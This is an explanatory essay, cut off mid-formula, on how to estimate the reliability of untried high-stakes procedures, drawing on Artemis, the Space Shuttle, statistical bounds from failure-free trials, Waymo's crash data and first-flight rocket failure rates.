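# How to Establish the Reliability of a High-Stakes Procedure That Has Never Been Run

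## What it means to trust a procedure before its first run

People usually judge whether something is reliable by its record. An airline knows how often a type of engine shuts down in flight, and a hospital knows how many patients die after a routine operation, because each has thousands of cases to count. A new rocket has no such record, and neither does a drug no human has taken, an operation no surgeon has performed, or an AI model nobody outside its laboratory has used. Whoever decides whether to go ahead has to rely instead on theory, tests of the parts, and resemblance to things that worked before.

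In February 2017, NASA had to consider whether to put astronauts on the first joint flight of the Space Launch System (SLS), a heavy rocket, and Orion, a capsule for four astronauts. The agency had planned to fly without a crew, but the Trump administration asked whether one could go. *A repeat of the space shuttle's bold test flight* (Davis, 2017) recounts that NASA had put people on the maiden flight of a launch vehicle only once, when John Young and Robert Crippen flew the Space Shuttle Columbia on STS-1 in April 1981. That flight ended well. NASA's acting administrator answered in a July 2017 memo (SpaceRef, *NASA Internal Memo*, 2017) that a crew could fly, most likely in early 2020, if NASA had more money and accepted more risk, but that the uncrewed plan was better on cost, schedule and technical risk together. The uncrewed flight, by then called Artemis I, ended in December 2022,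 and four astronauts flew on Artemis II in April 2026.

### The terms

A *first run* is the first time anyone carries out a complete procedure under real conditions, with real consequences. Whether a run counts as first depends on what the procedure includes. Artemis I was the first run of SLS and Orion together, but it carried no crew and only part of the life-support equipment. Artemis II was therefore the first run of the procedure for keeping four people alive on the way to the Moon and back.

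*Reliability* is the probability that a procedure succeeds on a run drawn from the conditions it will meet in use. A rocket that would reach orbit on 95 of 100 such launches has a reliability of 95% and a *probability of failure per run* of 5%. The *operating conditions* are the range of inputs and circumstances that occur in use, with their frequencies. For a heat shield, they include the speeds, angles and heating rates of all the returns it will make. A reliability figure means little unless the operating conditions are given. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim must state which properties it covers and what it assumes about the environment.

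Engineers also distinguish verification from validation. According to NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, verification shows that a product meets its written requirements, while validation shows that it accomplishes its purpose in the intended environment. In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, the computer scientist Daniel Jackson (2009) gives an example, which he says is simplified, of a system that met its requirements but failed to accomplish its purpose. The software of an Airbus A320 blocked reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning, because turning wheels were supposed to mean that the aircraft was on the ground. At Warsaw in 1993, an A320 landed on a wet runway and slid on the water without its wheels turning. The software blocked reverse thrust, as required, and the aircraft overran the runway.

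*Exposure* is how many people, machines or assets a failure could harm. Artemis I exposed a rocket, a capsule and a launch tower, and Artemis II also exposed four people. *Staged testing* moves from low to high exposure in steps, with a decision to stop or continue after each, as NASA did when it sent Orion around the Moon empty before sending it with a crew. A *stopping rule* is a condition, fixed in advance, that halts a test or sends it back a stage. Under the general rule in NASA's *Product Validation*, engineers who find a discrepancy should stop, report it, and work out whether the fault lies in the product or in the way they ran the test.

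### Two errors

A procedure can fail on its first run even if its plan looks sound, because the plan covers only the failures its writers anticipated. A reviewer can check all of those without finding the ones nobody thought of.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one, which no flight record could have supported. NASA officials had argued that for a vehicle with people on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman asked whether this meant that it was close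 to 1 or that it ought to be.

The other error is to take one success, after the first run, as proof of reliability. A procedure that fails 30% of the time, which almost nobody would accept for a crewed flight or an operation, still succeeds on 70% of first runs. If a thousand teams each tried such a procedure once, about 700 would see it work. Each would then have the same record, one success in one run, as a team whose procedure fails once in a thousand runs, but their next attempt would still fail 30% of the time. One success is much weaker evidence than one failure for telling a bad procedure from a good one. A procedure that fails 30% of the time is thirty times as likely to fail on its first run as one that fails 1% of the time, but the better procedure is only about 1.4 times as likely to succeed (99% against 70%).

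The early Shuttle may have been unreliable despite its initial run of successes. A press report reposted on collectSPACE described an internal NASA study that looked back over three decades of flights and estimated a 1 in 9 chance of catastrophe on each of the first nine missions. All nine returned safely. If the estimate is right, the chance of that was about 35%, so it took only modest luck. The estimate comes from a model applied in hindsight and nobody can check it directly, but nine safe landings do not refute it.

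Feynman saw the same reasoning in how NASA treated the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster joints. Hot gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights. Officials accepted the erosion because those flights had succeeded. They also claimed a safety factor of three, because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in an experiment. Feynman answered that the designers had never meant the seals to erode, so any erosion was a sign that the equipment was behaving in a way nobody understood.

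Reliability depends on how a procedure would perform across all its possible runs, so one good outcome does not establish it. The argument over Artemis II illustrates this. Artemis I had come back with damage to its heat shield, and NASA decided to fly the Artemis II crew behind a shield of the same design on a different path through the atmosphere. Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* recalls that Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher, called this "playing Russian roulette" with the crew. The crew landed safely, but that alone does not answer his objection, since a player of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver survives the first pull five times in six.

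NASA's measurements offer a better reply to Camarda. NASA (2026) counted nine spots where charred material had come off the Artemis II shield, against 103 on Artemis I. The shield's behaviour was also consistent with the ground tests engineers ran after Artemis I, according to the first post-flight assessment. Engineers had named a cause, changed the flight path because of it and correctly predicted less damage. A confirmed prediction about the mechanism is much stronger evidence than survival alone, but this one applies to the new flight path and is weak evidence of how the same shield would fare on the old one.

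### Why first runs are hard to judge

If a large procedure has 100 steps that all have to work, and each fails independently once in a thousand runs, the procedure fails about 10% of the time. Trying a step twenty or thirty times is unlikely to reveal a fault that rare, so every step can pass its tests even when the procedure is this unreliable. Backup systems make the procedure more reliable, but shared causes that disable several steps at once can undo the improvement.

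Adding up the steps also assumes that they behave in the assembled system as they did alone. At the launch of STS-1, the first Space Shuttle flight, the ignition of the solid boosters sent a pressure wave up the vehicle. Lai (1983), of the Shuttle's builder Rockwell, called the pressures much more severe than predicted. Wu (2020) adds that the predictions had come from analysis and scale-model tests, that the cockpit swung between −2g and +3.5g, and that the wave brought loads on parts of the orbiter to or near their design limits. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *6 things to know about the first space shuttle flight*, Young, one of the astronauts, later said that he and Crippen would have ejected if they had known about the damage to the body flap, a control surface at the tail. Engineers rebuilt the scale model and used it to develop a system for suppressing the wave before the second flight.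 STS-1 is rightly recorded as a success, but it was also the only test that exposed this fault.

Tests can also miss a fault because they do not reproduce the conditions of the real run. In a 2017 memo, NASA identified Orion's heat shield, which had a new design made of blocks, as the largest technical risk of the first flight. The material had a long history of ground testing. NASA's *After 15 Years, 1,000 Tests* reports more than 1,000 trials in arc jets, which blow extremely hot gas over a sample. Yet on Artemis I, charred material broke away in over 100 places. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, skipped out and come in again, and the heating eased between the dips. The ground tests of this manoeuvre had used much higher heating rates than the flight produced. Under strong heat, the surface turns to a porous char and lets out the gases that form beneath it. In the milder heat of the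 flight, the char formed slowly, the gas stayed in, and the pressure cracked the material. The reviewers had identified the right component, but the tests missed the fault because they were harsher than the flight.

NASA's Office of Inspector General (2024) lists other surprises from the same flight in *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit*: unexpected melting in the bolts that join the capsule to its service module, and 24 power-distribution anomalies that NASA traced to radiation. The auditors note that ground tests and models cannot replicate many features of space flight. But each stage of a staged test provides only the information that people manage to collect. The auditors report that engineers could not learn some things from this flight because cameras did not capture what they needed, recovery teams lost jettisoned hardware, and some telemetry was inaccessible.

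All this matters because some failures do irreversible harm. An empty capsule that burns up still yields data, but the same failure with a crew aboard would kill four people. NASA concluded from the Artemis I flight data that a crew would have been safe. Had NASA decided in 2017 to put astronauts on that flight, they would probably have survived the heat shield's fault, and many people would have taken their return as proof that the shield was fine.

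### What can be known beforehand

The decision-maker still has five sources of knowledge before a first run, each with a typical blind spot.

*Theory* describes the physics or biology of each step, but it doesn't account for anything the theorist left out or replaced with a fitted curve. NASA's formula for seal erosion was partly a fitted curve, and Feynman pointed out that its data were so scattered that erosion twice as deep as predicted was reasonable to expect.

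Tests of parts take few resources and catch most faults early, when they are easy to trace, but they miss faults that arise from interactions between parts. The National Research Council's committee notes that a system can be faulty even when all its components are correct.

*Analogues*, similar things that have already run, provide no evidence about whatever is new. Before Artemis I, Orion had flown once, in 2014, on another rocket and in a bare configuration. That flight succeeded, but it did not test the block heat shield, which first flew on Artemis I.

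Simulation can cover thousands of cases that would be impractical to try, but it misses any effect that its equations omit or its starting conditions get wrong.

The record of similar first runs corrects the optimism of people who know only their own plan. But it leaves out what is different about the present case, and people can disagree about which cases are similar. For example, Feynman cites a count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or 1 in 25, and NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people.

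Agreement between sources counts for less when they share an assumption. Before STS-1, analysis and scale models both put the ignition wave too low.

### The cost of waiting

More testing would reduce most of these uncertainties, but it can also delay a procedure's benefits, and in medicine people can die during the delay. Suppose a hypothetical treatment would save 100 people a month if it is sound, and doctors think it is 70% likely to be sound. Each month of delay then loses 70 lives in expectation. Suppose also that an unsound version would kill 1,000 people before anyone noticed, and that further tests would certainly reveal the fault. The tests would then prevent 300 deaths in expectation. They are worth doing if they take three months, because the delay loses 210 lives, but not if they take six, because it loses 420. Starting with a small first stage changes the calculation, because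 it reduces the number of people an unsound treatment could kill without requiring certainty first.

For NASA, putting a crew on the first flight and waiting both had drawbacks, mostly in time and money. Adding the crew would have cost $600 million to $900 million, according to Universe Today's *NASA Nixes Proposal Adding Crew to First SLS/Orion Deep Space Flight*. The memo also described the benefits as significant, because the agency would have finished one-off engineering sooner, reached cheaper production sooner and freed the second mission from some of its limits. Waiting can also add risk, since some hardware ages. The Inspector General's auditors warned that the SLS boosters have a limited life once workers start to stack them.

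A smaller step is not always safer. NASA considered making the first Shuttle flight a test of an emergency return, in which the crew would drop the boosters and tank, turn the vehicle round and glide back to Florida, but decided that going to orbit was safer. NASA could not fly the first mission without a crew because the Shuttle needed a pilot to land it.

Jackson describes dependability as a trade-off between benefits and risks, with the amount of evidence matched to the risk. The National Research Council's committee accepted that some systems society wants may be impossible to build to a suitable standard with present technology. But requiring a record of success before any first run would forbid every new procedure, and would have forbidden all those that people now trust. STS-1 flew after wind-tunnel work, five piloted glide tests and trials of individual components, and it succeeded.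 When Davis asked Crippen in 2017 about the plan to crew the first SLS flight, Crippen declined an interview but said that flying without a crew first seemed like "a good idea".

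## What can be concluded from few trials or none

Before anyone has run a whole procedure, its planners usually know something about its steps, and the simplest forecast multiplies the reliabilities of those steps. If a procedure has 50 steps that must all work, and each works 99% of the time independently of the others, the whole procedure works with probability 0.99^50, or about 60%. For the procedure to work 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 5,000 runs.

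Small errors in the estimated reliability of each step can greatly change the estimate for the whole procedure. If a procedure has 50 independent steps that must all succeed, reducing each step's reliability from 99% to 98% lowers the procedure's reliability from about 60% to about 36%.

Multiplication is also correct only if the steps fail independently. With every step still at 99%, the reliability of the whole procedure can be anywhere from 50% to 99%. If failures never coincide, each bad run has one failed step, and the fifty 1% chances of failure add up to 50%. If they always coincide, because a single power cut stops every step, the procedure fails only 1% of the time. Failures that cluster therefore make a procedure more reliable than multiplication suggests when every step has to work.

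When failures cluster, a backup is more likely to fail along with the unit it backs up. Two units that each fail once in 1,000 runs fail together once in a million runs if they are independent, but once in 1,000 if the same events disable both. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why even programs written by separate teams tend to fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard and the other program is more likely to fail on it too. Experiments with such programs found some gain in reliability, but much less than independence would give.

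### Trials without a failure

Trials of the whole procedure avoid guesses about how its steps combine. Let p be the probability of failure per run. If the runs are independent, the probability that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)^n. A large p makes an unbroken record unlikely, so the record is evidence against large values of p. By convention, statisticians reject any value that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the solution of

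(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 therefore gives np ≈ 3. By this result, called the *rule of three*, the failure probability p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence after n runs without a failure.

| Runs, all successful | Exact upper bound on p | Rule of three |
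|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | not usable |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |

One success in one run supports, at 95% confidence, only the claim that reliability is above 5%. A procedure that fails 94% of the time can't be ruled out, because it would still succeed on its first run 6% of the time, which is above the 5% cutoff. Showing 99% reliability at the same confidence takes 299 successes in a row, since 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 0.05. If one run fails, the requirement rises to 473 runs in total.

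Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% describes how severely the test challenges a bad system. If p were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The 95% is not the probability that the procedure is good, which also depends on how plausible a good procedure was before the test.

The calculation needs conditions that are hard to meet. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on assessing safety-critical software, describes the "proven in use" guidance in the industrial standard IEC 61508. Under that guidance, an assessor needs nearly 500,000 failure-free hours to claim 100,000 hours of operation without failure at 99% confidence. Throughout that time the software must not change, the operating conditions must match those of the intended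 use, and someone must notice every failure. Rocket makers break the first condition by correcting faults between flights. The same arithmetic applies to testing an AI model before release, since a sample of test conversations can easily contain no example of a rare behaviour.

### The rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession* gives a much more favourable number. After n successes in n runs, it puts the probability that the next run succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 2/3 after one success.

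Laplace began with a *uniform prior*, which means he treated every reliability r between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first run. A procedure with reliability r succeeds n times in a row with probability r^n, so after n successes he weighted each value of r in proportion to r^n. The weighted average of r is the integral of r^(n+1) divided by the integral of r^n. That is 1/(n + 2) divided by 1/(n + 1), which gives the rule's estimate of (n + 1)/(n + 2).

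The 2/3 and the 5% are consistent, because Laplace's figure is an average over all the reliabilities the procedure might have, while the 5% is the lowest reliability not ruled out by the record. Even under the uniform prior, one success gives little reason to trust the procedure, since it raises the probability of at least 99% reliability only from 1% to 2%.

Most of the 2/3 comes from the prior, which already gave the procedure an even chance of success. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on very high and very low reliabilities, gives 3/4 after one success. A sceptic who has watched eight similar procedures fail, and counts each failure as if it were this procedure's own, starts at 10% and moves to 18% after one success.

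It is not even clear which quantity the prior should be uniform over. Laplace's reasoning can also be applied to each step of the 50-step procedure separately. After one success of the whole procedure, each step has succeeded in its only run, so each gets a 2/3 probability of succeeding next time. The probability that the whole procedure succeeds next time is then (2/3)^50, or about 1 in 640 million, whereas applying the reasoning to the procedure as a whole gives 2/3. Both calculations use the same single success and a uniform prior that is meant to represent ignorance.

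Littlewood and Strigini used Laplace's formula to examine the common argument that a new product can be trusted because its makers' method has always worked. If all ten systems built with a method were sound, the formula gives a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh will not be. They thought even this was probably optimistic, since it assumes that the new project comes from the same population as the old ones.

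### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems must be far more reliable than any of these trials could establish. In civil aviation, the most often quoted requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this strictness is justified. At that rate, the chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 10%, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

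They then asked what can be inferred from a period of operation without failure. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure survives another t hours with probability t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but nearly all the confidence in the system must then come from that knowledge. Someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, and will test for only a thousand, must more or less believe before the test begins that the system can reach a million.

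Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or one every ten billion hours on average. Testing one copy of the system until it failed would take an average of 1,141,550 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and they remarked that such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten. The time needed is longer still, because one observed failure gives only a crude estimate of the rate.

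Repairing faults as testing finds them may still take far too long to reach the required reliability. Butler and Finelli studied an experimental program whose probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six recorded stages of debugging. They fitted a trend to these results and generously assumed that it would continue. On that trend, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aviation requirement, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of running. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

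Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that have to act only rarely. If a system acts once a day and engineers can test each case in a tenth of a second, they could in theory demonstrate the same reliability in about 16 months. A flight-control computer acts ten times a second or more, so testing it this way would save no time. Systems that act rarely also tend to take longer to process each case, which limits how much time engineers can save.

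Almost twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini held in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that their basic message still stood. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but after millions of simulated runs, an assessor has to worry less about the number of runs and more about whether the simulator is faithful and whether the checking program recognises a failure. Requirements had meanwhile become harder to verify. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had needed a probability of failure on demand of one in ten million, and a proposed British reactor needed one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also explained that the limit on what can be verified depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it. They had often been misread as proposing a fixed limit for all systems, such as one in 10,000.

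### Where prior confidence can come from

Engineers have reasons other than trials to trust new bridges and aircraft that lack long records. The obvious reply to the 1993 papers is that such reasons can supply the prior confidence that testing cannot. Littlewood and Strigini themselves examined the main reasons of this kind.

Past experience helps if the new design differs little from trusted ones, but nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Simplicity helps because a short program has fewer places where a mistake could go unnoticed. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, though the proof may contain errors and the specification may describe the world wrongly, as the A320's did at Warsaw. Engineers in other fields allow for such errors with safety margins. A bridge that can carry twice its expected load can probably carry the expected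 load, but software has no comparable measure of stress, and it can fail on one ordinary-looking combination of inputs.

A later proposal by Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby builds simplicity and proof into the design. The system has two channels. Channel A does the full job, and engineers can test it, but it is too complex for anyone to believe it free of faults. Channel B does little more than bring the system to a safe state when A fails, and is simple enough that it may have no faults. Littlewood and Rushby showed that the probability of the system failing is at most the probability that A fails multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. This avoids the trouble with ordinary backups, because nobody has to assume that two imperfect programs fail on different inputs.

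*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives an example in which each of those probabilities is one in 1,000, so their product is one in a million. The assessor must also allow for a common cause, such as a misunderstood requirement, that defeats both channels. The lowest probability accepted for this in British nuclear practice is one in 100,000. Adding this minimum gives a total of about 1.1 in 100,000, which is roughly ninety times better than either channel alone and rests on evidence that people can realistically gather. But ten elevenths of the remaining risk comes from the assumed common cause, which no test in the example measured, and the total is still about ten thousand times higher than one in a billion.

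### Conservative Bayesian inference

If a conclusion is to depend so heavily on prior confidence, the assessor needs a way to use that confidence without hidden assumptions like those in Laplace's uniform prior. One way is *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that evidence can justify, considers every prior that agrees with them, and adopts the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) sets out the basic version.

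It uses three numbers. The first is an engineering goal ε, the very low probability of failure per run that the designers aimed for. The second is θ, the assessor's confidence before any run that the actual probability of failure per run, p, is at most ε. The third is b, the required upper bound on p, which is less strict than the goal. The assessor doesn't specify how belief is spread above and below ε, so infinitely many priors fit.

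To find the worst of them, consider where belief would have to sit for a run of successes to be least reassuring. The share θ must lie somewhere between 0 and ε. Within that range, a procedure with p equal to ε is the least likely to have produced the successes, so the worst prior puts all of θ at ε. The remaining share, 1 − θ, lies above ε. Any of it between ε and b would count in the procedure's favour, so the worst prior puts all of it just above b, where the procedure misses the requirement but is as likely as a failing procedure can be to succeed n times. Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest confidence in p ≤ b that is consistent with the stated beliefs:

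confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a procedure fails at most once in 10,000 runs, and the requirement is at most once in 1,000, so θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and b = 0.001. After one success, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.9999 divided by (0.9 × 0.9999 + 0.1 × 0.999), which is 0.9001, a gain of about a hundredth of a percentage point. The gain is small because a procedure that meets the goal and one that just misses the requirement would both almost certainly succeed on the first run. After 1,000 successes, the two terms are 0.814 and 0.037, and confidence rises to 0.957.

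The number of successes needed depends heavily on θ. The assessor reaches 95% confidence after 830 successes if θ is 90%, but only after about 5,710 if θ is 10%. The classical bound, which ignores prior beliefs, requires 2,995. No number of successes can justify a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor never gave a reason to believe one.

The method therefore leaves open the hard question of why anybody should believe θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the assessor take similar systems that passed similar checks, find what fraction turned out after long use to be free of safety faults, and lower that figure somewhat for doubts about the data. This is sensible, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that hardly anyone was collecting such data. Nobody was recording, for instance, how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

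### When continued success lowers confidence

The formula above assumes that runs are independent. Salako and Zhao also worked out what happens if the assessor allows for dependence between runs. In their model, one success can make the next more likely, perhaps because the test cases are similar and all easy, or because the checking program misses failures.

They found that confidence that the system meets the requirement at first rises with each success and eventually falls, if the assessor gives any weight to such positive correlation and cannot claim any chance that the system is entirely free of faults. In the example above, if the assessor allows a 1% chance that the runs are positively correlated, confidence under the worst-case assumptions climbs from 90% to about 98% at 4,500 successes. It then drops to 82% at 30,000 and to 38% at 50,000, although the procedure has never failed.

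The reason is that the record has become too good. A procedure that fails once in 10,000 runs should have failed about five times in 50,000, so the hypothesis the assessor held with 90% confidence now fits the evidence badly. In the worst case, the correlation between runs is total, and if the first run succeeds, all the others do too, whatever the procedure would do in real use. An unbroken record of any length fits that possibility equally well, so the assessor ends up doubting the test.

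The record might instead mean that p is far below one in 10,000, but the method counts that possibility only if someone has argued for it, and the assessor has not. The fall is best treated as a reason to gather more evidence, such as an independent check of the test cases. Salako and Zhao found that an argument that the procedure may have no faults also prevents the fall. If the 90% in the example were confidence that the procedure has no faults, confidence would rise to about 99% and stay there. A few isolated failures can also help, because they show that the test can produce a failure.

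*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method from confidence in a bound to the lowest probability that the next m runs will all succeed, which a decision-maker is more likely to ask about. The solution allows for past failures and lets the assessor divide the possible values of p into several ranges and state how likely p is to lie in each.

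The conservative method can require about ten times as many failure-free runs as the uniform prior. For about a 99% chance that the next 46 runs all succeed, an assessor using the full uniform prior needs 4,602 runs without a failure. An assessor who keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of p, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000, needs 46,861. After one failure, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320. Both assessors give each range the same probability and have seen the same results, so the tenfold gap without failures comes from the exact shape of the uniform curve inside the ranges, for which nobody had given any evidence. The conservative answer also depends on where the assessor divides the ranges. If they are too coarse, a single failure makes the claim impossible to establish, however many successes follow.

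### Driverless cars

The same arithmetic has been applied to driverless cars. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers, who had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles, without a death to claim the same safety at 95% confidence. Even in 2020, Zhao and colleagues put the total for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, at only a little over 20 million miles on public roads.

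They also recalculated RAND's figure with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than people would need 69 million miles without a death, while one only 10% confident would need 476 million.

Waymo's cars have now covered about the distance that RAND named. Waymo's figures for five metropolitan areas add up to 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, which is too few to support much of a comparison. RAND's threshold also applies only to a record with no deaths, and one death raises it to about 435 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes separately.

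Less severe crashes happen often enough for the counts to be useful. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, a reduction of 82%, which implies roughly 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. For crashes with serious injury or worse, it reports 55 fewer, a reduction of 95%, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that wide, because a count of three is hard to reconcile with an underlying average above eight.

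It remains uncertain whether the comparison is fair. According to Clubic, Waymo builds its benchmark from police reports and local mileage, and applies a 32% correction to the human injury figures because people often do not report minor crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would still be more than 70%. The choice of comparison group is harder to adjust for. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the average human-driven fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the figures may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. It also cites Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who warns that aggregate dashboards can understate unusual cases.

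In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published an outside check covering about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Operators of driverless cars must report contacts that a person would never mention to the police, so the researchers removed those before comparing the rates. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, they reviewed 736 crashes involving automated vehicles in general, and only 22% were ones a reasonable person would report. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers, very close to the company's own figure. In Austin, its overall crash rate was 4% higher,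 but the sample was small. The researchers could not make the same comparison for other companies, which do not have to disclose their driverless mileage.

So there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the streets where they have driven. To conclude that they also kill fewer, one has to assume that fatal crashes fall roughly in proportion to serious ones, which is plausible but has not yet been measured. That assumption could be wrong if rare software faults cause deaths in ways that have little to do with ordinary collisions.

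A driving record also comes from a particular version of the software on particular roads. Waymo has driven 8.6 million of its miles in Atlanta. If those miles were the only evidence and included no deaths, the rule of three would still allow a death rate there up to about 32 times the human one. It is reasonable to count miles from other cities too, but Zhao and colleagues showed that their value depends heavily on the assessor's confidence that the new setting is no more dangerous. They supposed that a car had driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, just enough to satisfy their confident assessor. If that assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing there. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80% about 170 million. The same figures apply to a new version of the software in the same city.

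## How often new rockets fail on their first flights

Littlewood and Strigini complained that hardly anyone recorded how new software turned out. Rocket launches are better recorded because they are hard to hide, most have a clear outcome within hours, and several organisations count them. Anyone preparing to fly a new rocket can base a starting estimate on how earlier ones fared. But published failure rates for early flights range from 10% to 73%, depending largely on what counts as a new rocket and who built it.

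### NASA's estimate

Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, found the lowest failure rate, using a NASA database of launches from 1980 to 2017. They counted a rocket as new if its design was completely new or if an existing model had a significant change, such as a new engine or a different upper stage. They included only experienced developers, defined as those with at least five successful launches. They used the first two flights of each rocket because the two had similar records and including both gave a larger sample. Of 151 launches, 15 failed, or 1 in 10, with a 90% confidence interval from 1 in 16 to 1 in 7.

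A rocket with more engines has more ways to fail, so Cross and Vesely also estimated a failure rate for each type of part. They sorted the 15 failures by the type of part responsible, then divided each type's count by the number of those parts that had flown. They applied these rates to a hypothetical two-stage rocket. It has three liquid-fuelled engines and two solid boosters at the bottom, and two engines on the upper stage. Each engine and booster has its own steering gear, and the fairing, the shell around the satellite, has to come off in flight.

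| Part | Failures among parts flown | Number on the example rocket | Chance of failure on first flight | Same, with credit for proven parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics (electronics and software) | 2 of 151 | 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| First-stage liquid engines | 2 of 203 | 3 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Solid boosters | 1 of 161 | 2 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Upper-stage engines | 3 of 148 | 2 | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Stage separation | 3 of 220 | 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
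| Fairing separation | 3 of 149 | 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Steering gear | 1 of 512 | 7 | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Whole rocket | | | 13.4% | 9.0% |

Each first-stage engine, for example, has a 0.985% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one of three fails is 1 − (1 − 0.00985)³, or 2.9%. Multiplying the chances that each group of parts works gives a 0.866 chance that the whole rocket works, so its chance of failing is 0.134, or about 1 in 7.5. This is higher than the general figure of 1 in 10 because the example rocket is more complex than average.

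The failure rates for individual parts are based on very few failures. Only one of 161 solid boosters failed, so at 95% confidence the true failure rate could be up to about 2.9% per booster, nearly five times the rate used in the calculation.

### Why models of mature rockets understate the risk

Engineers often forecast a rocket's reliability by *probabilistic risk assessment*. They list the ways each component could fail, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates. Cross and Vesely point out that these models typically describe a mature rocket, whose early faults engineers have already found and corrected. The models leave out or understate design errors, poor quality control, installation mistakes and unexpected effects of the environment. They also miss failures that share a cause. Such causes are still present on the first flight because engineers have been able to do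 only limited testing of the whole system. An average rocket can be ten times as likely to fail on its first flight as it will be once mature.

*Reliability growth* is the fall in failure probability as early runs reveal faults and engineers correct them. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which advises the US government on launches, studied more than 800 American and European missions and found that reliability growth was one of the most significant influences on launch reliability. In Cross and Vesely's data, failures become rarer over the first ten flights and then occur more or less at random, so they consider a rocket mature after ten flights.

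For their example rocket, the estimated failure probability starts at 0.134 and falls to 0.070 after one flight without a failure, 0.048 after two, 0.024 after five and 0.013, or 1 in 75, after ten. Cross and Vesely give no formula, but these estimates match

0.134 × 1.1 / (1.1 + n),

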